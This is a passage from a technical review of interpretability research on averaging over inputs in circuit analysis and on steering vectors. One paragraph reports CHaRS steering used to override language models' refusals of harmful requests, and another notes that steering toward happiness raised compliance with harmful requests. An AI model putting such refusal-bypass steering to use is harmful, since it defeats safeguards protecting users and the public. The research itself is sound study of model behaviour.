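The covariance was the larger term in about 37 per cent of the 756 estimates. Some of these cases may be noise, because each group contained at most 11 prompts. After correction for multiple testing, the covariance differed significantly from zero in about half of the GPT-2 estimates but only 12 to 13 per cent of those for the two Gemma models.

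The share also depends on how researchers choose the features. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with features that were active at the end of at least 10 per cent of prompts and whose activity there best predicted the outcome by their measure. The covariance was then the larger term in only 3 to 4 per cent of cases in the Gemma models. Rarely active features tend to have larger covariances because their activation varies a lot relative to its mean.

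Predicting the effects of actual ablations gives better evidence that the variation is real. Guo and colleagues made one prediction from the sensitivity measured on the prompt itself and another from the average sensitivity on similar prompts. Using the prompt's own sensitivity reduced the average error by about half in GPT-2 and by almost three-quarters in Llama. In the two Gemma models, the reduction was only 10 to 16 per cent, so the average sensitivity did nearly as well.

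### Averaging over two directions of a test

The same problem can arise when researchers average two versions of a test on the same heads. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave a small Pythia model sequences containing either 50 copies of one symbol and 150 of another, or the reverse. They measured how the counts changed the model's preference between two incorrect answers.

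To find the heads responsible, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from the opposite condition. This should move the model's preference from its low-count value to its high-count value, or the reverse. They scored each direction from 1 (a change of exactly the right size) through 0 (no improvement) to negative values, and averaged the two scores. If a set of heads scores 1 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, the mean of 0.7 meets the researchers' threshold, even though the replacement achieves less than half of the expected change in the second direction. Li and colleagues therefore report the directions separately.

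In their main experiment, the averaging did little harm. Their reported means imply that the scores for the two directions differed by no more than about 0.05. The order of the symbols mattered much more. The same change in counts shifted the model's preference by 0.24 when one symbol came first and by 1.97 when the other did. A single head accounted for most of the effect in the first case, but 12 heads accounted for only about two-thirds of it in the second.

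Li and colleagues also chose eight heads using one order and tested them on another. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. Some sets worked well on a new order, but others left the result further from the target than making no replacement. The worst scores may exaggerate the failure because the score divides the error by the size of the original effect, which is small for some orders.

Some of the findings carried over to ordinary language. The researchers chose eight heads using only symbols with yes-or-no answers, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers.

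### Missed differences and false ones

Averaging over all inputs may hide a real difference, as in the name-order case, but searching for a separate circuit for each kind of input may produce differences that come only from the search. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the search on the same kind of input. If circuits for common and rare words differ no more than two circuits for common words do, the difference in structure is not evidence of specialisation.

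If the circuits do differ more, researchers can then run each one on both kinds of input. A specialised circuit should do better on its own kind. This is stronger evidence than comparing the circuits' parts, but it applies only at the level tested. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested connections between heads and blocks, and they say that features inside those parts could still be specialised. Opiełka and colleagues found such a difference. The same heads mattered in every question format but produced very different vectors.

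Tan and Drori's feature is silent when the repeated name comes second, so setting it to zero in those sentences changes nothing. Zero ablation therefore can't show whether the rest of the model would respond to the feature there. A researcher could test this by copying the feature's activation from a sentence where the repeated name comes first into a matching sentence where it comes second. If the correct name's score rises by the usual amount, the feature works the same way in both orders and differs only in when it is active. If the score doesn't change, the later parts of the model also treat the two orders differently.

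## Steering with one averaged direction

Researchers also use group averages to change how a language model behaves without retraining it. They add a steering vector to the model's activations on every new input. The vector is usually the model's average activation on examples that show some behaviour minus its average on examples that don't.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common version called contrastive activation addition. Each training example is a question *x* with two possible answers, *y*₊, which shows the behaviour, and *y*₋, which doesn't. The researchers run the model with each answer in turn and record the activation *a* at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

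*v* = E[*a*(*x*, *y*₊) − *a*(*x*, *y*₋)]

Steering replaces the activation *a* at the last word-piece of a new input with *a* + *λv*. The multiplier *λ* sets the strength, and a negative *λ* pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Unlike mean ablation, steering keeps the variation between inputs. If the activation is 3 on one input and 7 on another, a shift of 2 turns them into 5 and 9. But every input gets the same shift, and homogeneity requires that shift to have the same effect on each one. This can fail for two reasons. The training differences may vary, so their average may match none of them. Even if they were all identical, later layers could respond differently to the shift, which might push a neuron past its threshold on one input but not on another.

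### Inputs pushed the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering input by input, whereas earlier studies had mostly reported average effects. They measured a model's preference for the behaviour as the score it gave to *y*₊ minus the score it gave to *y*₋. For each input, they measured this preference at seven values of *λ* from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope is the input's steerability.

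A steerability of 2 means that raising *λ* by 1 adds 2 to the preference, which multiplies the odds of choosing *y*₊ over *y*₋ by *e*², or about 7.4. A negative steerability means that raising *λ* makes the model less likely to choose *y*₊ over *y*₋. Steerability doesn't show whether the answer changes, since a preference that rises from −6 to −3 still leaves *y*₋ the more likely choice.

A dataset's steerability is the slope for the average preference, which equals the average of the slopes for individual inputs. It can therefore be positive even when the vector pushes many inputs the wrong way.

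The researchers used 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions that a language model had written to probe other models' personality and behaviour. They computed each vector from 40 per cent of a dataset, used 10 per cent to choose the layer, and tested the vector on the rest. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some. Most inputs lay around a single value when the median was high, but when it was low they often formed two clusters on either side of it, one of which was sometimes negative. In many of these low-median datasets, the vector shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs. The overall effect was weak because sizeable effects in opposite directions offset each other, so strengthening the vector would have made the model worse on the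 inputs where steerability was negative.

Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. The options were labeled A and B, and in some datasets the answers themselves were "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced both in the training examples, so any constant difference between the letters should have cancelled out of the average, but steerability still depended on which answer was the target. The model was easier to steer toward B in a dataset about accepting correction, and toward A in one about self-awareness. "Yes" was generally an easier target than "No".

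Suppose a vector adds 1 to the preference for the behaviour and 2 to the preference for the option labelled B. Steerability is then 1 + 2 = 3 when B shows the behaviour and 1 − 2 = −1 when A does. On a dataset balanced between these two cases, the average is 1, which matches the vector's effect on the behaviour itself, but the vector makes the behaviour less preferred on half of the inputs.

Answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others. Tan and colleagues suspect there are other biases of this kind. Their tests were all multiple-choice, so they can't show how often steering goes wrong when a model writes freely.

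To test whether steering vectors work in other contexts, the researchers took vectors from the original prompts and applied them to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering was weaker on average, but datasets that had been easy to steer usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors tended to transfer less well when the added instruction changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is a problem because people often want steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

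The same datasets also tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77). How hard a dataset is to steer may depend partly on the behaviour or the questions that represent it, and not only on the network.

### Predicting when one direction is enough

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. He used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets from the same collection.

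Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher directional agreement, which is the cosine similarity between each training difference and the steering vector, the average of those differences. If the differences are (2, 0) and (2, 0), their average is (2, 0) and both similarities are 1. If they are (2, 5) and (2, −5), the average is still (2, 0), but both similarities are only about 0.37.

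The other property is how well the vector's direction separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. Suppose that, measured along this direction, activations without the behaviour average 0 and those with it average 2, and that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. Adding the whole vector moves every activation up by 2. The table shows how many activations without the behaviour lie above the midpoint, 1, before and after the shift:

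| Standard deviation of each group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |

The averages are the same distance apart in both rows. But when activations vary widely within each group, the shift moves only a fifth of them across the midpoint. A larger multiplier would move more of them across, but Braun notes that strong steering can degrade the text a model writes.

Both properties predict which behaviours are hard to steer, but not which inputs steering will fail on. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the network represents the behaviour. He also found that different styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works is not necessarily the network's own direction for the behaviour.

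Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful single direction usually exists, and that the problem is often finding the right layer and strength for each concept. Before steering, they measured how well the training differences agreed at each layer. When they searched only the 15 layers with the best agreement, they needed about 40 per cent fewer trials on average to get within 5 per cent of the best score. Tan and colleagues had used one layer per model for all their datasets, which might have made some behaviours look harder to steer than they are, but Tan and colleagues had also checked the choice of layer and found that the best one was much the same for many datasets.

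Robertson and colleagues separate two reasons why training differences point in different directions. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions. If the five pairs give different directions for the same question, the prompt wording is probably the cause, and they treat this variation as noise that better prompt construction can remove. If the pairs give similar directions for each question but the direction changes from one question to the next, an average over questions represents the individual questions poorly. They call this variation between questions granularity.

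Concepts with higher granularity tended to take longer to search (*r* = 0.44) and reach lower best scores (*r* = −0.46), so search difficulty is not the whole explanation. Granularity, however, accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the best scores. These scores also summarise performance over many questions, so even a vector at the ideal layer and strength could push some inputs the wrong way.

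A single direction may also fail because the information at that layer is in a form that later layers can't yet use directly. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this on tasks with one-word answers. He applied the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer and counted how often the correct word came top. He also trained a small network to correct the activations first, to find out whether the information was there in a less direct form. The two measures give three cases:

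| Output step alone | With the trained correction | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Often right | Often right | A difference of averages works |
| Rarely right | Often right | It fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Rarely right | Rarely right | No method works |

Billa compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and consistent wording. The highest score from the output step alone predicted how well a concept could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-8B, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points for continents but typically by less than 1 point for whether a number is odd or even.

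The result partly follows from the measure, because if the output step can already decode the concept at some layer, a vector from that layer is likely to favour the target word directly. The prediction also did not hold on five more varied tasks, such as arithmetic and analogies, where the correlation across tasks was 0.18 and not significant. Still, steering had no effect on any of the five at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where many researchers would steer by default, but it worked at later layers. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a concept has no single direction.

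### A different shift for each cluster

Some researchers have replaced the single average with several. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) start from optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one set of points onto another. Here, the most efficient plan is the one with the smallest total squared distance moved. If the activations with and without a behaviour form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape and size, the optimal plan moves every point by the difference between the means, which is what ordinary steering does.

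It is not ideal if the activations form clusters that need different shifts:

| | Without the behaviour | With the behaviour | Shift needed | Result of the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Cluster 2 | (10, 0) | (14, 0) | (4, 0) | (12, 2) |

The average shift is (2, 2), which moves neither cluster to its target. Abdullaev and colleagues' method, CHaRS, clusters each of the two sets of activations separately, then uses optimal transport to match clusters between the sets. It moves a new input by a weighted average of the clusters' shifts, giving the nearest clusters the most weight. An input at (0, 0) would move by roughly (0, 4), and one halfway between the clusters would still move by (2, 2).

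The researchers first used CHaRS to override refusals of harmful requests, testing seven models on 104 requests. A single shift succeeded on 74 to 95 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, and CHaRS succeeded on 80 to 98 per cent, or one to seven more requests per model. On 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, Llama3-8B gave toxic replies to 4.8 per cent without steering, 1.9 per cent with an earlier method that shifts and rescales all activations by one rule, and 1.2 per cent with CHaRS. CHaRS also worked on an image generator. People comparing pairs of images preferred its sketch style to the earlier method's 79 per cent of the time, but its "cyberpunk" style only 54 per cent of the time.

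In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) form clusters at individual attention heads and pair each cluster that lacks the behaviour with one that has it. They choose the pairs so that the resulting directions are as similar as possible. For each input, the method then picks a single direction, either the nearest cluster's or the one that best matches the input's activation.

The main test of IDEEA used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can score well on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment", so the researchers multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Averaged over six models, the two versions of IDEEA improved this score by 34 and 29 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for SEA, the best of the older methods.

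Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers occupy several regions of activation space, such as those for confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a fixed direction can push a model into the refusal region. In Llama2 7B, a fixed shift at the same kind of location left refusals at 31 per cent of answers, while the better version of IDEEA reduced them to 8 per cent. But SEA also reduced them to 8 per cent, and it scored highest overall on two of the six models. SEA applies the same operation to every input, though one more complicated than a shift, so avoiding refusals doesn't require a different direction for each input.

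*MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It covers four tasks (spatial relations, counting, distance and depth) and divides the training examples for each task into five clusters. Each cluster's representative is a real example from that cluster rather than a mean. For a new question, the method applies a combination of the directions from the three clusters whose representatives most resemble it.

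When the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions, the overall mean fell in an empty area between the clusters. Such plots can distort distances, but assigning new questions to the nearest cluster identified the right task, out of four, 77 per cent of the time, which supports at least some grouping. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, average accuracy was 50.9 per cent without steering, 49.7 per cent with a single average direction and 68.0 per cent with MAST. The gain from MAST was smaller on Qwen2-VL-7B, from 77.4 to 80.8 per cent.

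Chen and colleagues also report that the directions of different clusters conflict. The five representatives' directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 for distance and 0.06 for depth. The mean of five equally long directions with an average similarity of 0.03 is less than half as long as each of them, which explains why averaging weakens the effect. But each direction comes from one example, and unrelated random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are also almost at right angles, so some of the apparent conflict could be noise.

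### Several parts or a better fit

Steering with several directions can work better than steering with one even if the concept doesn't have several parts in the network. A method that uses many clusters can also use just one, which gives the single shift, so a researcher who is free to choose the number of clusters should rarely do worse than with the single shift. For one of Abdullaev and colleagues' models, the main result equals the best score from tests with different numbers of clusters. Choosing the number of clusters after seeing the scores could explain some of the gain.

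The clustering procedure also returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contain any. Suppose the activations for one concept lie evenly along a curve, and the best direction turns gradually from one end to the other. Steering with three clusters would then work better than steering with one, and ten might work better than three, even though the curve has no separate parts. If the concept did have three separate parts, performance should rise up to three clusters and then level off. Abdullaev and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of clusters and success. Wang and colleagues got their best results in Llama2 7B with five or six clusters, but six was the most they tried.

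Two other tests by Wang and colleagues also count against a simple division into separate parts. When they let the data determine the number of clusters at each head, performance fell in all six models, though it should have improved if the clusters matched real divisions. Performance also fell, compared with the nearest-cluster version, when they dropped the rule that keeps the directions similar and let each input use any pair of clusters. They attribute the first result to noise in the clustering, which is plausible, and the second to the loss of coherence among the directions. But if keeping the directions similar improves steering, what they have in common must matter a good deal.

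How the clusters are matched also affects the success rate. Abdullaev and colleagues tried matching every cluster equally with all the target clusters. Under their formula, this pulls each input towards the average of the targets instead of moving it by the average shift. With five clusters in Qwen2.5-7B, this method succeeded on 42 per cent of requests, compared with 91 per cent for the ordinary single shift and 95 per cent for optimal transport. Pulling different inputs towards one average state can therefore work far worse than moving them all by the same shift. The advantage of optimal transport is less certain, because matching each cluster with its nearest target reached 94 per cent with seven clusters, only one fewer successful request.

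The gains from MAST are too large to dismiss as a slightly better fit. But counting objects and judging depth are different tasks, and one average over all four tasks unsurprisingly suits none of them. The comparison with that average therefore can't show that counting alone has several parts. Having several directions isn't enough to produce such gains, since ACT, another method based on clusters, barely improved on no steering (51.1 per cent). The benefit also did not persist when the researchers obtained the directions from contrasting instructions instead of correct and incorrect answers.

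Finding several components in a steering vector is not evidence against homogeneity, because the same combination could have the same effect on every input. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between matched activations to split a steering vector into components. They report that a vector for unsafe text contained components related to refusal, and that removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This helps to explain side effects such as one found earlier, where steering a model towards happiness made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

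The results support the conclusion that the best shift often depends on the input. They don't establish that the concepts have separate parts, because the dependence could come from the topic, the answer format, a gradual curve in the representation or the way later layers respond. A stronger test would use cluster 1's direction on cluster 2's inputs and vice versa. If the clusters are real parts of a concept, each direction should work well on new inputs from its own cluster and badly on inputs from the other. Researchers could also repeat the test with the same number of random groups, to measure how much extra directions help when the grouping is arbitrary.

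Studies of CHaRS, IDEEA and MAST should also report steerability for each input. Their success rates are averages, which can rise because inputs that a single vector already helped now do even better. Only a comparison on the same inputs would show whether the inputs that Tan and colleagues found moving the wrong way now move the right way.
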